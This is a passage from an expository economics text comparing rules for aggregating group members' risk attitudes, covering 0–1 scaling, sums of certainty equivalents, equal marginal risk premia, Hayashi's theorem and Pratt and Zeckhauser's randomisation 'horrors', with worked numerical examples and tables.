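
An older proposal sets each person's utility at 0 for their worst outcome and 1 for their best. Kenneth Arrow credited the idea to Abraham Kaplan in 1951, and Dhillon and Mertens gave it an axiomatic basis in 1999 under the name relative utilitarianism. Its defenders say that treating everyone's best outcome as equally good is a matter of fairness, whatever people feel. Critics reply that the range between best and worst can matter far more to one person than to another, as in Luce and Raiffa's example of a rich person and a poor one taking a gamble over one dollar.

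Money has no natural maximum, and a CRRA utility with γ of 1 or more falls without limit as consumption approaches zero, so the group has to choose both endpoints, and its choice affects its risk aversion. Suppose a couple has a shared consumption of 5, the endpoints are 1 and 10, and the spouses have γ of 1 and 4. The couple's γ is 1.16. If someone adds an option that could pay 100, the upper endpoint moves to 100 and the couple's γ rises to 1.30, even for gambles that don't involve the new option.

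The 0–1 scaling does not prevent reversals either. With endpoints of 1 and 10, lowering the cautious spouse's γ from 4 to 2 raises the couple's γ from 1.16 to 1.34. Fleurbaey and Zuber found no clear counterpart to Proposition 2 for this scaling, even with the upper endpoint at the poverty line.

Fleurbaey and Zuber also object that, between the worst and best outcomes, 0–1 scaling places a more risk-averse person's utility curve above a less risk-averse person's. Society would therefore always do better to add the more risk-averse of two possible newcomers, and a planner might even welcome illnesses that make people more cautious. The scaling can also produce extreme inequality. For any total, Fleurbaey and Zuber construct preferences for which the best division gives almost everything to one person. Their own scale is a limiting case of 0–1 scaling, reached as the two endpoints converge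 on z.

### Adding certainty equivalents

A certainty equivalent is the sure amount of money that a person values as much as a gamble, so rescaling the person's utility does not change it. Chambers and Echenique (2012), in *When does aggregation reduce risk aversion?*, look for rules under which a household that shares risk is less risk-averse than each of its members. They also require unanimity and an invariance condition. Of the rules that qualify, only the sum of certainty equivalents is quasiconcave over sure allocations, meaning it never ranks a mixture of two sure allocations below both of them. *When does aggregation reduce uncertainty aversion?* (2009) gives a corresponding result for prospects with unknown probabilities.

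Such a household is bold because it values a gamble at the highest sum of certainty equivalents that any division can achieve. One possible division gives the whole gamble to a single member, so the household values the gamble at least as highly as any member does.

For CRRA members, giving everything to the boldest member is always the best division. If the members' γs are 1 and 4, the toss between 50 and 10 is worth 22.36 when the bolder member takes it all, but only 17.46 in total when they split it equally. If the cautious member receives a sure 5 and the bolder member takes the rest, the total is 20. The household therefore has the same risk attitude as its least risk-averse member. Its risk tolerance never falls when a member's rises, but the other members' attitudes have no effect. The sum also doesn't depend on how the members divide a sure total, even if one of them gets nothing.

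When all members share the same outcome, no member can bear the risk for another. The group then values a gamble at the average of the members' certainty equivalents, and for small gambles its risk aversion γ is the arithmetic mean of theirs. If a member becomes more risk tolerant, the average rises for every gamble while the value of a sure amount stays the same, so the rule is monotone for any choice between a gamble and a sure amount.

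It does not obey expected utility theory, as the next table shows for a couple with γ of 1 and 4. In each of the last two rows, a coin gives the couple 30 on heads. On tails, they get the toss between 50 and 10 in one row and a sure 16.5 in the other.

| Prospect | Certainty equivalent, γ = 1 | Certainty equivalent, γ = 4 | Average | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toss between 50 and 10 | 22.36 | 12.57 | 17.46 | 16.76 |
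| Sure 16.5 | 16.50 | 16.50 | 16.50 | 16.50 |
| 30 on heads, the toss on tails | 25.90 | 15.46 | 20.68 | 20.01 |
| 30 on heads, 16.5 on tails | 22.25 | 19.75 | 21.00 | 20.96 |

Under the averaging rule, the couple prefers the toss to a sure 16.5. But if it has to commit before the first coin falls, it plans to take the 16.5 on tails, and when tails comes up, it wants to change the plan. Each spouse is consistent, but the chance of 30 changes the size of their disagreement, measured in money, so the average ranks the two options differently.

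Monotonicity can also fail when every option is risky. Suppose a couple keeps a fixed share of its wealth in a risky asset for 50 years, with an average excess return of 4 per cent, a standard deviation of 20 per cent and a riskless rate of zero. One spouse has γ = 1. The sum of the spouses' certainty equivalents is highest at a risky share of 52 per cent if the other has γ = 4, but at almost 100 per cent if the other has γ = 10. At high shares, the certainty equivalent of the spouse with γ = 10 is so close to zero that a further loss barely changes the sum, so the sum is higher if the couple follows the bolder spouse.

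In *Robust Decisions for Heterogeneous Agents via Certainty Equivalents* (Balter and Schweizer, 2021), a planner applies a second utility function to the certainty equivalents before combining them. This outer function determines how much a low certainty equivalent counts. If it is a logarithm, the planner maximises the product of the certainty equivalents. In the 50-year example, the best share under this rule falls from 40 per cent at γ = 4 to 18 per cent at γ = 10.

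### Equal marginal risk premia

Aliyev's proposed rule leads to the same logarithm from a different starting point. Let V_i(W, α) be spouse i's expected utility when the couple has wealth W and puts a share α of it into the risky asset. The amount of wealth that the spouse would give up for a slightly smaller share, per unit of reduction, is the marginal risk premium

π_i = −(∂V_i/∂α)/(∂V_i/∂W).

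It is positive for a spouse who finds the share too high and negative for one who finds it too low. The couple chooses the share at which

λ₁π₁ + λ₂π₂ = 0.

Aliyev explains the rule with an imagined bargain. If the couple starts at the bolder spouse's preferred share, the cautious spouse would pay more for a small cut than the bolder one would need in compensation, so both could gain from the cut. With equal weights, they keep cutting until the two amounts are equal. If the cautious spouse's weight, λ₂, is twice the bolder spouse's, λ₁, they stop only when the bolder spouse would need twice as much as the cautious one would pay.

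For small risks and CRRA utility, the premium is approximately

π_i ≈ Wσ²γ_i(α − α_i),

where α_i is the share that the spouse would choose alone. Putting this into the condition gives

α ≈ μ/[σ²(λ₁γ₁ + λ₂γ₂)],

so the couple behaves as if its γ were the weighted arithmetic mean of the spouses'. In a market where spouses with γ of 1 and 4 would hold 100 and 25 per cent in shares, the couple holds 40 per cent. The bolder spouse is 60 percentage points from their ideal and the cautious one only 15, but each point matters four times as much to the cautious spouse.

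Aliyev proves monotonicity for both CRRA and exponential utility by showing that a spouse's marginal risk premium rises with both the risky share and that spouse's risk aversion. If a spouse becomes more cautious, the weighted sum of premia becomes positive at the old share, so the couple has to reduce the share to bring the sum back to zero. The solution always lies between the spouses' own preferred shares, so no other share would be better for both. A spouse who gains bargaining weight pulls the share towards their own preference. Under CRRA, wealth has no effect on the result.

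In Aliyev's simulated couple, one spouse has γ = 4. Averaging the two spouses' γ implies a risky share of about 62, 50 or 36 per cent when the other spouse's γ is 4, 6 or 10, respectively. When the couple instead maximised the sum of their utilities, the share stayed between 57 and 62 per cent.

For CRRA spouses, π_i equals −W times the derivative of the logarithm of the spouse's certainty equivalent with respect to α. The rule therefore selects the share that maximises

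λ₁ log CE₁ + λ₂ log CE₂,

where CE_i is spouse i's certainty equivalent. This extends the rule to gambles of any kind, but it also shows that the couple violates expected utility theory. The last column of the table of coin tosses ranks the prospects by this measure when the weights are equal, and it contains the same change of plan as the average.

Aliyev's guarantee covers the choice of how much of one risky asset to hold, but not every choice between two gambles. Suppose a couple gets 1 if a coin lands heads. If it lands tails, they get either a sure 10 or a risky option with an even chance of 5 or 16, and they must choose between these before the coin falls. One spouse has γ = 0.2. The risky option raises that spouse's certainty equivalent for the whole prospect by 1.7 per cent. It lowers the other spouse's by 5.4 per cent if that spouse has γ = 1, but by only 0.1 per cent if γ = 4, because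 the outcome on heads then determines almost the whole certainty equivalent. With equal weights, the couple picks the sure 10 if the other spouse's γ is 1 and the risky option if it is 4. Maximising the sum of certainty equivalents gives the same choices.

### Two rules with nearly the same result

Aliyev shows that a weighted sum of utilities can come close to equal marginal risk premia if the couple divides each spouse's Pareto weight by that spouse's marginal utility at present wealth. This is Fleurbaey and Zuber's scale with z set to present wealth. With CRRA utility and a riskless rate of zero, the couple's problem is then the same as it would be at a wealth of 1, where Aliyev had already proved that the risky share always falls when a spouse becomes more cautious.

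Aliyev also derives a similar scale from a problem in which the spouses divide a sure sum for private consumption. Under the usual formula, the division depends on their risk aversion, even though there is no risk. For two spouses with equal weights to split the sum equally, whatever their γs, the formula must again divide each spouse's weight by their marginal utility at that split.

But a scale that moves with wealth makes plans unstable. Suppose a couple whose members have γ of 1 and 4 has a wealth of 1 and expects to invest again if its wealth doubles. Using the scale for its current wealth, it plans to hold about 75 per cent in shares after the doubling. Once its wealth has doubled, it recalculates the scale and holds 40 per cent instead. A fixed z avoids this conflict but brings back the reversals far from z.

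The other rule multiplies the spouses' utilities, each raised to the power of its weight, and takes the expected value of the product. Addoum (2017) applied this criterion to American couples entering retirement. When both γs are above 1, the utilities are negative, so Aliyev reverses their signs and minimises the product. Multiplying powers of the same consumption adds their exponents, so the couple has a CRRA utility function with

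γ_couple = λ₁γ₁ + λ₂γ₂.

Such a couple follows expected utility theory, and its γ rises whenever either spouse's does, at every level of wealth. By Harsanyi's theorem, it must sometimes violate unanimity. Suppose spouses with γ of 2 and 4 and equal weights compare two gambles. The first pays either 6 or 60, with equal chance. The second pays 10, except for a 1 in 500 chance that it pays only 1.

| Person | Certainty equivalent of 6 or 60 | Certainty equivalent of 10 or rarely 1 |
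|---|---|---|
| Spouse with γ = 2 | 10.91 | 9.82 |
| Spouse with γ = 4 | 7.56 | 6.94 |
| Couple with γ = 3 | 8.44 | 9.14 |

Both spouses prefer the even chance of 6 or 60, but the couple chooses the other gamble. The bolder spouse values the chance of 60, and the cautious spouse fears the other gamble's rare payoff of 1. Someone with γ = 3 cares less about the 60 than the bolder spouse does and less about the 1 than the cautious spouse does. Violations like this can't occur when one option is a sure amount, because the couple's certainty equivalent for a gamble lies between the spouses'.

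The order of multiplication and averaging matters. If the couple first takes each spouse's expected utility and then multiplies the results, monotonicity can fail again. For exponential utilities with absolute risk aversions A₁ and A₂ and equal weights, Aliyev's solution implies a household risk aversion of

(A₁² + A₂²)/(A₁ + A₂).

With A₁ = 4, this falls from 3.67 to 3.31 when A₂ rises from 0.4 to 1.6. Aliyev also gives an example of a reversal under Nash bargaining, which maximizes the product of the spouses' gains over what each would get without an agreement.

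### Averaging choices or taking the median

A group can also take a weighted average of the risky shares its members would choose alone, without combining their utilities. Each share is proportional to 1/γ, so the group's γ is the weighted harmonic mean of its members' γs. Gu, Peng and Zhang (2024) use this rule in their model of Australian couples. The rule has the same effect as splitting the money according to the weights, investing each part as its owner wishes and recombining the parts. The group's risky share rises whenever a member's preferred share does.

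Aliyev objects that the rule does not follow from maximising a weighted sum of utilities. Another problem is that averaging shares treats each percentage point as equally important to every member. If spouses with γ of 1 and 4 would hold 100 and 25 per cent alone, the average is 62.5 per cent, which is equally far from both ideals. With a standard deviation of 20 per cent, that gap is equivalent to losing 0.28 per cent of wealth a year for the bolder spouse and 1.1 per cent for the cautious one. At 40 per cent, the losses are 0.72 and 0.18 per cent, and their sum is about a third lower.

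Whether this imbalance matters depends on who bears the risk. If each member keeps the result of their own part, both get what they want, and 62.5 per cent is just the total. If both experience the whole result, as in Aliyev's model, the average puts most of the burden on the cautious spouse. The group also can't use the average to decide whether to accept or reject a single gamble. If it uses the harmonic mean as its own γ in such cases, it can violate unanimity too. In the example with γ of 2 and 4, the harmonic mean is 2.67, and someone with that γ also prefers the gamble that both spouses reject.

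The median share is also monotone, since raising one member's preferred share never lowers the median. Each CRRA member likes a share less the further it is from their ideal in either direction, so the median also wins a majority vote against any other share. If three members prefer shares of 100, 50 and 25 per cent, the group holds 50 per cent, even if the most cautious member's γ falls from 4 to 3 or rises to 40. The median therefore gives members little reason to exaggerate, but it doesn't reflect how strongly they object, and it offers no compromise when the group has only two members.

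In choices about portfolios, the member with the middle γ always has the median share, so a group that follows the median acts like that member. In other votes, the middle member can be outvoted. If three people with γ of 2, 3 and 4 vote on the two gambles in the last table, the people with γ of 2 and 4 outvote the one with γ of 3. A group can still act like its middle member by adopting that member's preferences for all decisions instead of voting each time, but then it will sometimes go against the majority.

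Voting can also make a group less consistent than its members. *Group decision rules and group rationality under risk* reports an experiment that separated the effects of discussion from those of the voting procedure. Subjects faced Allais problems, pairs of choices in which people often violate the rule that mixing the same prospect into two gambles should not change their ranking. Discussion made almost no difference on these problems, but the voting procedure made groups' choices depart further from expected utility theory than individuals' choices did.

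### Changing the utility functions

All these rules take CRRA utility as given. Sung and Wincelberg (2026), in *Risk Aversion Reversals*, look for utility functions that do not cause the problem. Like Apesteguia and Ballester, they study individuals whose choices are partly random, and they call it a reversal when a more risk-averse person chooses the safer option less often. In their example, Anne has γ = 0.8 and Bob has γ = 0.3, and Anne's choices are less noisy. Offered a sure 8 or an even chance of 4 or 12, Anne has a 60 per cent chance of taking the sure 8 and Bob has a 57 per cent chance. Tripling all the payoffs changes these chances to 62 and 65 per cent, so Bob now looks more cautious.

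More flexible assumptions about the noise do not prevent reversals. Sung and Wincelberg let the noise differ between people and between pairs of options, as long as it varies continuously with the options. They prove that reversals are then unavoidable exactly when the ratio u_B''(x)/u_A''(x) has no upper limit, where A is the more risk-averse person. For CRRA utility, the ratio is proportional to x^(γ_A − γ_B), which grows without limit as x rises. Using certainty equivalents instead of expected utilities does not prevent reversals either, which matches the failures of the rules that combine certainty equivalents.

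If the ratio does have a limit, there is a multiple k for which k·u_A − u_B is concave. Suppose a member with utility u_B becomes more cautious and the group now counts that member's utility as k·u_A. If two gambles have the same average and one is a more spread-out version of the other, the member's preference for the safer one counts at least as strongly in the group's sum as before, so the group can't switch to the riskier one. For this to hold when the riskier gamble also has a higher average, k·u_A − u_B must be decreasing as well. Stephen Ross proposed this stricter way of comparing risk aversion in 1981.

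Sung and Wincelberg identify two kinds of utility functions that meet their condition. In one, every member's absolute risk tolerance has the form a_i + bx, with the same b for all members and a different a_i for each. Under efficient sharing, the group's absolute tolerance is then

(a₁ + … + aₙ) + bW.

This formula does not include the Pareto weights or the division of the total, so a rise in any a_i always makes the group more tolerant. But the members' attitudes become more alike as they get richer. With b = 0.5, someone with a = 0 has γ = 2 at every x, while someone with a = 1 has γ = 0.67 at x = 1 and 1.96 at x = 100. The family cannot describe two people whose values of γ are constant but different.

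The other kind mixes two fixed functions, so that each person's utility is p·f(x) + (1 − p)·g(x), where f is more risk-averse than g and a higher p means a more cautious person. A member's expected utility from any gamble changes linearly as p rises, so with fixed weights the group's choice between two gambles can change only once. If the safe option has the higher expected utility under f and the risky one under g, the change is towards safety. If the safe option is higher under both, but by a smaller margin under f, the change can still be towards risk, and f must then be rescaled.

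Sung and Wincelberg suggest that researchers set an upper and a lower limit for risk aversion and estimate p for each person. A mixture of two CRRA functions does not have constant relative risk aversion. If a person's utility is half log x and half the CRRA function with γ = 4, their relative risk aversion is 2.5 at x = 1, 1.33 at x = 2 and 1.00 at x = 10. A couple with γ of 1 and 4, equal weights and shared consumption has the same values, because its utility function is the same up to a constant factor.

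The table compares the rules for a couple with γ of 2 and 4, equal weights and a shared outcome.

| Rule | Couple's γ for small gambles | Where monotonicity holds | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual sum of utilities | 3 at a consumption of 1, 2.4 at 2 | Near a consumption of 1 | Result depends on the unit of money |
| Equal marginal utility at a fixed z | 3 at z, 2.4 at 2z | Near z, and for any gamble against a sure z | Reversals far from z |
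| Equal marginal utility at present wealth | 3 | Portfolios with one risky asset | Plans change as wealth changes |
| 0–1 scaling | Depends on the endpoints | No general guarantee | Irrelevant options affect choices |
| Sum of certainty equivalents | 3 | Any gamble against a sure amount | Expected utility |
| Equal marginal risk premia | 3 | Portfolios with one risky asset, and any gamble against a sure amount | Expected utility |
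| Expected product of utilities | 3 | Everywhere | Unanimity |
| Average of preferred shares | 2.67 | Choice of a risky share | Ignores how much each point matters to each spouse |
| Median of preferred shares | None for two people | Choice of a risky share | Ignores the strength of objections |

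## Whether a group can have a single, sensible risk attitude

The rule in the table that is monotone everywhere violates unanimity, and the rules that respect unanimity either allow some reversals or depart from expected utility theory. A theorem that Hayashi circulated in 2020 and published in 2023 explains why. If a society follows expected utility theory, respects unanimous preferences and becomes more cautious when its members do, then a single person's preferences determine its choices. Pratt and Zeckhauser found that in most groups, the better of two gambles depends on how the members would divide the payoff, so the group has no definite attitude to risk until it has settled the division.

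### Hayashi's theorem

The theorem concerns gambles over allocations, which are lists of what each person receives, and it assumes that each person cares only about their own consumption. Hayashi has in mind public decisions such as how to respond to the risk of a pandemic, where each policy largely determines who gains and who loses.

Hayashi's monotonicity axiom requires that if each person in one society is at least as risk-averse as their counterpart in another, the first society must be at least as risk-averse as the second. "More risk-averse" means the same as in Pratt's theorem, which compares choices between gambles and sure outcomes. Since a sure outcome is a special case of a gamble, only parties who rank all sure outcomes alike can be compared this way. Any two people who prefer more money to less meet this condition, but two societies may not, because their sure outcomes are allocations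 and they can disagree about whether one person's gain is worth another's loss.

The proof is short for two people who receive only money.

1. Suppose first that both people are risk-neutral, with utilities x₁ and x₂. By Harsanyi's theorem, society maximises α₁x₁ + α₂x₂. One more unit for the second person is always worth α₂/α₁ units for the first, however much each of them has.
2. Now give both people risk-averse utility functions. Both have become more cautious, so society must also be more cautious than before. It must therefore rank all sure allocations exactly as the risk-neutral society did.
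3. Harsanyi's theorem applies to the new society too, possibly with different weights. If both people have the utility √x, society maximises β₁√x₁ + β₂√x₂. One more unit for the second person is now worth (β₂/β₁) × √(x₁/x₂) units for the first.
4. This rate depends on what each person has, while the rate in the first society was constant. No positive β₁ and β₂ can make the two societies rank all sure allocations alike, so only one person can have any weight.
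5. If that is the first person, society ranks sure allocations by x₁ alone. It must keep this ranking whatever the two people's risk attitudes are, so the first person remains in charge.

Step 3 allows any weights, so rescaling the utilities does not avoid the result. The reversals in earlier sections depended on the choice of λ, but this result holds for every choice.

Hayashi proves the theorem for any number of people and goods. With several goods, people can differ in how they rank sure bundles. The person in charge can then change, but only if someone's ranking of sure bundles changes. If money is the only good, everyone prefers more of it, so the same person is always in charge.

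The argument also covers public goods, provided there is at least one private good. It does not cover a group whose members all experience a single common outcome. Such a group can satisfy both axioms by adopting the preferences of whichever CRRA member has the median γ, though that member may change as members' risk aversion changes. This works because the median γ rises if everyone becomes more cautious, and the median member shares any unanimous preference.

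### When two cautious people choose the gamble

Hayashi illustrates the conflict with two people who have the same attitude to risk. At first both are risk-neutral, and society maximises x₁ + x₂. Then both become risk-averse, and society maximises x₁^ρ + x₂^ρ, where ρ is between 0 and 1. Suppose ρ = ½, and one option gives the first person 16 and the second person 1 for certain. The other option has a 90 per cent chance of giving each person 8 and otherwise gives them nothing.

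| Both people's utility | Society's utility from 16 and 1 | Society's expected utility from the gamble | Society's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| x | 17 | 14.4 | sure allocation |
| √x | 5 | 5.09 | gamble |

The society of cautious people takes a gamble that the risk-neutral society rejects. In both societies, the first person prefers the sure 16 and the second prefers the gamble, but the relative size of their utility differences changes. When both are risk-neutral, the first person loses 8.8 in utility from the gamble and the second gains 6.2. When both are cautious, the loss is 1.45 and the gain is 1.55.

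The function √x in the sum describes how each person feels about risk, and it also makes society averse to inequality, because an extra unit adds more to the total when it goes to the poorer person. The cautious society is more averse than the risk-neutral one to the 10 per cent chance of nothing, but it dislikes the gap between 16 and 1 even more. Hayashi shows that for any unequal allocation, there are more equal ones that the cautious society considers better and the risk-neutral society considers worse. The cautious society still favours a gamble among these more equal allocations if the gamble also includes a small enough chance of any other outcome, however bad.

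### Whole allocations and divided totals

The rule that members' absolute risk tolerances add up applies to gambles over a total that the members then divide. This is a different problem because every group prefers a larger total, so any two groups rank guaranteed totals the same way and their risk aversion can be compared.

Suppose the two people in the example can redivide whatever they receive. The sure option is then a total of 17, and the gamble is a 90 per cent chance of a total of 16. The cautious society would divide any total W equally, which gives it a utility of √(2W). Its utility is 5.83 from the sure option and 5.09 from the gamble, so it now takes the sure option, as the risk-neutral society does. The gamble looked better before because the sure option gave one person 16 and the other 1.

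Hayashi notes that studies of how a group divides a total still add members' utilities, so the ranking of possible divisions changes with members' risk attitudes. Looking only at totals hides this change, but the group's risk tolerance still need not rise when its members' does. Jouini and colleagues, for instance, find that it can fall at some levels of wealth even when both members become more tolerant.

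### Three ways out and what they cost

Hayashi names two ways to avoid putting one person in charge. Society can let risk attitudes affect how it ranks sure allocations, or it can stop deferring to unanimous preferences about gambles. Hayashi also observes, in closing, that expected utility theory forces a society's aversion to risk and its aversion to inequality to move together. This suggests a third way, which is to relax the theory for the society but not for its members.

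A similar conflict arises even for one person. Fleurbaey and Zuber (2020), in *A new puzzle in the social evaluation of risk*, consider how to judge whether someone with one risk attitude is better off than someone with another. They show that three principles cannot all hold:

- A person whose situation is at least as good in every possible state of the world is at least as well off overall.
- The evaluation respects each person's own preferences between gambles.
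- Risk attitudes do not matter when there is no risk.

Suppose a cautious person and a bold person face the same gamble. By the third principle, they are equally well off in each state once the gamble is over, so by the first, they are equally well off beforehand. This holds for every gamble, so their risk attitudes can never affect how well off they are beforehand. But this contradicts the second principle, which requires the evaluation to follow each person's ranking of gambles, because the two rank some gambles differently.

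#### Letting risk attitudes count without risk

The usual weighted sum of utilities takes this course, and Hayashi compares it to the approach of James Mirrlees and others to optimal taxation. It keeps expected utility and unanimity, but it requires society to know people's risk attitudes even when dividing a sure sum of money, where nothing they do would reveal those attitudes. It also leaves no general concept of collective risk aversion. If a change in people's attitudes alters society's ranking of sure allocations, the societies before and after the change can't be compared in terms of risk aversion.

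Fleurbaey and Zuber nevertheless consider this one of two reasonable ways out of their puzzle. They suggest scaling utilities, as in *Fair Utilitarianism*, so that risk aversion counts as a burden even in good outcomes. A lucky cautious person would then count as worse off than an equally lucky bold person. Many people will find that odd, since the danger that troubled the cautious person has passed.

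#### Giving up full unanimity

Hayashi's other proposal is to reject the assumption that a risk attitude is simply a taste for which each person is responsible. Several philosophers and economists already doubt that unanimity is a good guide when people disagree about the probabilities, since they may favour the same option for incompatible reasons. Hayashi's theorem suggests that it may be a poor guide even when everyone agrees on the facts.

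Society could replace everyone's utility function with a common one that ranks sure outcomes as people do but ignores their attitudes to risk. Fleurbaey and Zuber regard this as the other reasonable solution, but they warn that if the common function were risk-neutral, society would greatly overestimate how well off a cautious person is when facing a substantial chance of a heavy loss. They know of no theory for choosing a reasonable common function. Using an average of the members' own functions, as they suggest, would bring back the problems of adding utilities.

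A milder version keeps unanimity for risks that affect everyone equally. In *Assessing risky social situations*, Fleurbaey (2009) defends a class of criteria based on the equally distributed equivalent, the amount that, if everyone had it, would be as good for society as the actual allocation. Fleurbaey and Zuber describe one form in which society replaces each possible allocation with its equally distributed equivalent and then applies people's actual utility functions to the resulting gamble.

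Suppose society always ranks sure allocations by √x₁ + √x₂, whatever people's attitudes to risk. Giving one person 16 and the other 1 is then as good as giving each 6.25, so the choice in the earlier example is between a sure 6.25 and a 90 per cent chance of 8. If both people are risk-neutral, they value the gamble at 7.2, and society takes it. If both instead have the utility x^(1/4), they value it at 5.25, and society refuses it. Here, greater individual risk aversion makes society more cautious, as expected.

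But society will sometimes overrule everyone. Suppose a coin toss decides which of two risk-neutral people gets 16, while the other gets nothing. Both prefer the toss to a sure 6.5 each. Society treats either result as equivalent to 4 each, so it chooses the 6.5. Someone who objects to the inequality that the toss must produce may welcome this choice. When members have different attitudes to risk, society must also evaluate the common outcome that the rule produces, and adding members' utilities with constant weights can again produce reversals.

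The philosopher Simon Blessenohl has posed a related dilemma, in which someone choosing for people with different risk attitudes must sometimes pick either an option that everyone likes less than another or one that is sure to turn out worse than another. *Risk Attitudes and Justifiability to Each* (2022) proposes resolving it by considering the complaints each person could make about a choice.

#### Relaxing expected utility for the group

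The sum of certainty equivalents, which Chambers and Echenique single out for households that share risk, satisfies both of Hayashi's axioms without letting one person's preferences determine the group's. It ranks sure allocations by their total, whatever people's risk attitudes are. When someone becomes more cautious, the value of gambles falls but the value of sure allocations doesn't change.

Fleurbaey and Zuber show a problem with using certainty equivalents to compare how well off people are. Suppose one person has utility √x and an even chance of an income of 10,000 or 40,000, which is worth a sure 22,500 to them. A risk-neutral person has an income of 9,000 or 37,000 in the same two states, which is worth a sure 23,000 to them. The second person is better off by this measure but is certain to end up poorer than the first.

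A government that relied on the measure might plan an education programme that makes the next generation less risk-averse but poorer in every state. The programme could raise their certainty equivalents, but once the government knew the state of the world, it would see only that the programme made them poorer and would want to cancel it. Fleurbaey and Zuber therefore consider this the least appealing of the three options. Their example compares people with different risk attitudes, which a fixed group need not do. However, a fixed group that adds certainty equivalents also makes plans that it later wants to change.

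### Groups for which the division does not matter

A group that shares a total can have a single risk attitude in one special case, when every member's absolute risk tolerance is a_i + bx with the same slope b. The group's tolerance then doesn't depend on how the total is divided. Sung and Wincelberg call utilities of this form equicautious HARA (hyperbolic absolute risk aversion).

Pratt and Zeckhauser explain that if their three oil companies' risk tolerances have a common slope, the companies can decide whether to buy the drilling lease before they agree on how to split its costs and revenues. A lease worth buying under one efficient split is worth buying under all of them. If the companies take on several ventures, they also lose nothing by sharing each one separately.

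Two CRRA members with γ = 2 form such a group. Each values a coin toss between 50 and 10, or any fixed share of it, at a third of the better outcome. If they split the toss 30 to 70, it is worth 5 to one and 11.67 to the other. If they split it equally, it is worth 8.33 to each. The values add up to 16.67 in both cases, so the members can compare the toss with any sure total without first discussing the split.

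CRRA members with different γs fall outside the special case because their risk tolerances have different slopes. Even members with the same γ can fall outside it if they have uncertain outside income that they do not share. Each member then evaluates the group's gambles with a derived utility function, the average of u_i(w_i + x) over their possible outside wealth w_i. This function remains exponential if the member's original utility is exponential, but with CRRA utility it generally no longer belongs to the family. Partners in a firm often keep such income separate because they can't monitor one another's earnings or may be able to influence their own.

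### Why the best gamble can depend on the division

Pratt and Zeckhauser illustrate the other kind of group with one member whose utility is log x and another whose utility is −e^(−x). The first member's absolute tolerance equals the amount they receive, x₁, while the second's is always 1. The group's tolerance is therefore x₁ + 1, so it depends on how much of the total goes to the first member.

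The table applies their example to a coin toss between a total of 10 and a total of 2. Each row shows an efficient division, with a different Pareto weight for the first member and a weight of 1 for the second. The last column adds the two members' certainty equivalents, which gives the sure total that could make both as well off as the toss does.

| First member's weight | First member gets | Second member gets | Worth to first | Worth to second | Equivalent sure total |
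|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 7.32 or 1.16 | 2.68 or 0.84 | 2.91 | 1.39 | 4.30 |
| 1 | 7.93 or 1.56 | 2.07 or 0.44 | 3.51 | 0.96 | 4.47 |
| 2 | 8.55 or 2.00 | 1.45 or 0.00 | 4.13 | 0.48 | 4.62 |

Suppose the group can have a sure 4.47 instead of the toss. If the members plan to divide the total as in the first row, the sure 4.47 is better, because it could give both of them more than the toss does. If they plan to divide it as in the last row, the toss is better. They cannot choose until they have agreed on the division.

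This can also be shown on a graph with the first member's expected utility on one axis and the second's on the other. Each option's efficient divisions trace a curve, which Pratt and Zeckhauser call the option's Pareto frontier. The frontiers of the toss and of the sure 4.47 cross at the point in the middle row. From that point, giving the first member one more unit of utility lowers the second member's by 1.00 if the group has the toss and by 1.35 if it has the sure total. The toss is therefore better for favouring the first member, and the sure total is better for favouring the second.

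### A coin toss between two rejected options

When two frontiers cross, the members may gain by choosing between the options at random. Pratt and Zeckhauser require unanimous consent for any departure from what members already have, and they call a gamble unacceptable if no way of dividing it would satisfy everyone. They prove that for any group outside the special case, from almost every starting point, there are two gambles that are each unacceptable, though everyone would accept a random choice between them. They call this a Horror, an acronym for "Happily Okays Randomized Risks Over Rejects".

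Suppose a group has two members. The bolder one has a γ of 1 and now holds 10, and the more cautious one has a γ of 2 and now holds 1.82. Option A gives them a sure total of 11.70, which is 0.12 less than they hold now. Option B gives them an even chance of a total of 110 or 2. No division of either option is acceptable to both. Under A, at least one of them must end up with less. Under B, any division worth 10 to the bolder member is worth at most 1.818 to the cautious one, which is slightly less than 1.82. But both would agree to toss a coin between A and B if they divided the results as follows.

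| Prospect | Worth to bolder member | Worth to cautious member |
|---|---|---|
| What they have now | 10.00 | 1.82 |
| Option A, divided 9.35 and 2.35 | 9.35 | 2.35 |
| Option B, divided 102.24 and 7.76, or 1.17 and 0.83 | 10.94 | 1.50 |
| Coin toss between A and B | 10.12 | 1.83 |

The bolder member would veto A with this division, and the cautious member would veto B. The coin toss gives each a chance of getting the option that suits them.

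The general proof fixes the Pareto weights and traces the path of efficient utility pairs as the total rises. A gamble between two totals yields average utilities on the straight line between two points of this path. If the path is curved, some of these averages lie off it, on a path with different weights. There the frontier of the gamble and the frontier of a sure total cross at different slopes, so a mixture of the two options can achieve utility pairs beyond both frontiers. Showing that this can happen at almost any starting point is harder. Pratt and Zeckhauser, who compare the paths to the filaments of a rope, do it by showing that any interior point on a curved path lies on a straight line between two points of some other path.

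With common slopes, every path is straight. For members with γ of 1 and 2, efficient payoffs satisfy x₁ = λx₂², where λ is the bolder member's weight relative to the other's. This path is curved for every λ, so horrors exist from every starting point at which both members have something. Pratt (2000), in *Efficient Risk Sharing*, identified all the exceptions outside the special case. They arise only for particular linear sharing rules, and CRRA members with different γs have no efficient linear rule. If members also disagree about probabilities, only groups with exponential utility avoid horrors.

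The gains from randomising can be small. In the example they are about 1.2 per cent for the bolder member and 0.5 per cent for the cautious one, even though option B's better total is 55 times its worse one. Tossing a coin adds roughly 0.4 and 0.2 per cent if the options are a sure 5.6 and an even chance of 20 or 2, and the members have 4 and 1.6. Pratt and Zeckhauser acknowledge that such behaviour may be rare in practice.

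They also argue that it is less unreasonable than it looks. In their analogy, a couple could take a holiday playing tennis in the Bahamas or shopping in Paris. Each spouse would rather stay at home than go on the other's holiday, so neither trip is acceptable to both, whatever its length. Yet both might prefer tossing a coin between the trips to staying at home. This would be inconsistent for an individual, because someone who would rather stay at home than take either trip has no reason to want one chosen at random. It can make sense for the couple because the coin gives each spouse a chance of getting the holiday they want.

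The defence works only if the members can commit to accepting the coin's result. If the coin selects option A, the bolder member has 9.35 and would rather return to 10. A group with fixed Pareto weights does not need the coin. With the weights used for the table, A and B both give a higher weighted sum of utilities than the present holdings, and B gives the highest, so the group would choose B and leave the cautious member worse off. A group can have one consistent attitude to risk if its members accept such losses, but not if each member can veto any decision.

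### When the group faces other risks

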